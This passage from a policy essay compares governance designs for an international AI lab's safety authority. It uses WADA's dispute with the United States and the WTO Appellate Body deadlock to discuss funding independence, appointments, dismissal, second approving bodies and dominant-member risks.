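WADA has continued to make decisions that the US opposes. In September 2026 its executive committee unanimously approved limits on host countries' role in testing at the Olympic and Paralympic Games (Xinhua, *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition*, 2026). From January 2027, the host's anti-doping agency will not plan the tests or choose which athletes are tested. WADA's stated reason was a possible conflict of interest (Xinhua, *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events*, 2026). The host can still help with logistics, education, investigations and contacts with the police.

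Los Angeles will host the 2028 Games, so the US will be the first country to host under these rules. Tygart objected to them. WADA's spokesperson linked American opposition partly to the unpaid dues, according to Athletics Illustrated's *WADA and USADA at it again* (2026). The rules still look more like legitimate direction than retaliation, because they apply to every future host and WADA adopted them well before the Games. WADA's vice-president, Yang Yang, also said that the Olympics already used an independent process, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026).

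A joint lab could divide the work in its data centres in the same way. The host state could supply guards and deal with local emergencies, while the safety authority decided which models to test and kept the host's citizens off the most sensitive cases.

WADA's experience suggests that a watchdog can withstand pressure from its largest government funder, though not cheaply. WADA lost three years of payments from that funder and then planned to spend more, but the funder pays only about 8% of its budget. A lab that depended on one state for half its money could not have done the same.

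### The costs of insulation from everyone

Rules that require several parties to agree can leave a watchdog unable to work. The US blocked appointments to the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization for several years, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear appeals. A joint lab could let members of the safety authority stay on until their successors are appointed, or let an outside body choose the successors if the parties haven't agreed after 90 days. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a European Commission representative who could break ties on their lab's governing board.

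The danger of deadlock depends on whether the lab can keep working while seats on the authority are empty. If each large run needs the authority's approval, the lab halts when the authority has too few members to approve runs, so states that want the lab's models have a reason to fill the seats. If the lab can proceed unless the authority objects, those same states gain from keeping the seats empty.

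Sharing decisions also makes it harder to know whom to blame. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper about military uses of AI, illustrates this with a formula. If *n* parties share responsibility and each coordinates with the others with probability α, the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(*n* − 1) / *n*. When α is 0.95, that share is 48% for two parties and 13% for six. These figures come from an assumed formula, not from measurements. Sahoo and colleagues would give one body a binding veto, with thresholds set in advance, but they acknowledge that hostile actors might capture that body.

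In the disputed training run, each body might work less carefully because it expected the other to catch its mistakes. If their errors were independent, requiring both approvals would still be safer than relying on one careful body, unless each body's error rate rose from 30% to about 55%. The lab could discourage this carelessness by publishing each body's findings under its own name and recording which body was right.

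An authority that nobody can influence may also drift. Its members would still care what their colleagues thought, and if they chose their own successors, they might gradually come to represent the views of a few research institutes. The direction of the drift would depend on who those colleagues were. Colleagues who worked mainly on catastrophic risk would blame the authority for every accident but seldom for blocking a useful model, while those who hoped to work for AI companies might be more impatient with delays.

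Wrongful refusals would be harder to correct than wrongful approvals, because nobody learns how a blocked run would have turned out. The council could ask outside experts to re-examine a random sample of both refusals and approvals. If the authority had become too strict or too lenient, the council could then adjust the acceptable level of risk for future runs.

An isolated authority might also have nobody to defend it. WADA had the IOC on its side when the US stopped paying. A safety authority with no ties to governments, scientists or the public could have excellent legal protection and still lose it if the member states amended the treaty. Regular public reports and hearings in national parliaments could win it some allies without giving them any control over its findings.

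### One dominant member or several equals?

A lab with one dominant member needs protection mainly against that member's money and votes. In a lab like Forethought's, where the US could make most appointments alone, the other members could ask to nominate the candidates from whom the US would choose, and ask that dismissal require votes from several of them. Publishing overrides would be useful even if American voters approved of them, because the other members would learn what risks the US was taking on their behalf.

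| Device | One dominant member | Members of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Other members nominate and the dominant member chooses | Outside bodies nominate and a majority of members appoints |
| Dismissal | Needs votes from several other members, then a tribunal | Needs two-thirds of all members, then a tribunal |
| Budget | Several years' money paid in advance | A reserve of about one year |
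| Overrides | Full reasons go to every member | Each state's vote is public |
| Second approving body | Other members appoint and fund it | Draws its staff from outside the members' own agencies |

A second approving body would be most valuable in a lab dominated by one state, since that state could put the same pressure on everyone in a single authority. The other members would have to fund the second body themselves, or the dominant state could cut off funding to both. This would give the other members a real veto, which the dominant state might refuse to accept. As a compromise, the second body could have the power to delay a run for 60 days, after which the dominant state could go ahead only by publicly overruling it. The delay would give the other members time to object, and would do little harm to the dominant state if it was acting in good faith.

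No rule can stop a dominant member from leaving to build its own models. If it could take most of the staff and computing power with it, even a threat to leave might persuade the others to give up their protections. The founders could reduce this danger by placing some data centres in other countries and requiring long notice before withdrawal, but a state that could afford its own lab would always have a strong bargaining position.

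If the member states had equal power, no single state could cut off the authority's funding or dismiss its head, so a smaller reserve would be enough. The greater danger would be members protecting one another, so a full-time board should decide individual findings, as at AMLA. Appointments should need a majority instead of unanimity, because unanimity would let any member block an appointment and leave the seat empty.

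A lab of equals would also gain less from a second approving body if all its members felt the same pressure to catch up with the US and China, because both bodies would answer to the same governments and tend to approve the same dangerous runs. The founders might do better to keep one approving body and spend the money on a separate accident investigator, or on outside experts who are free to publish their disagreement.
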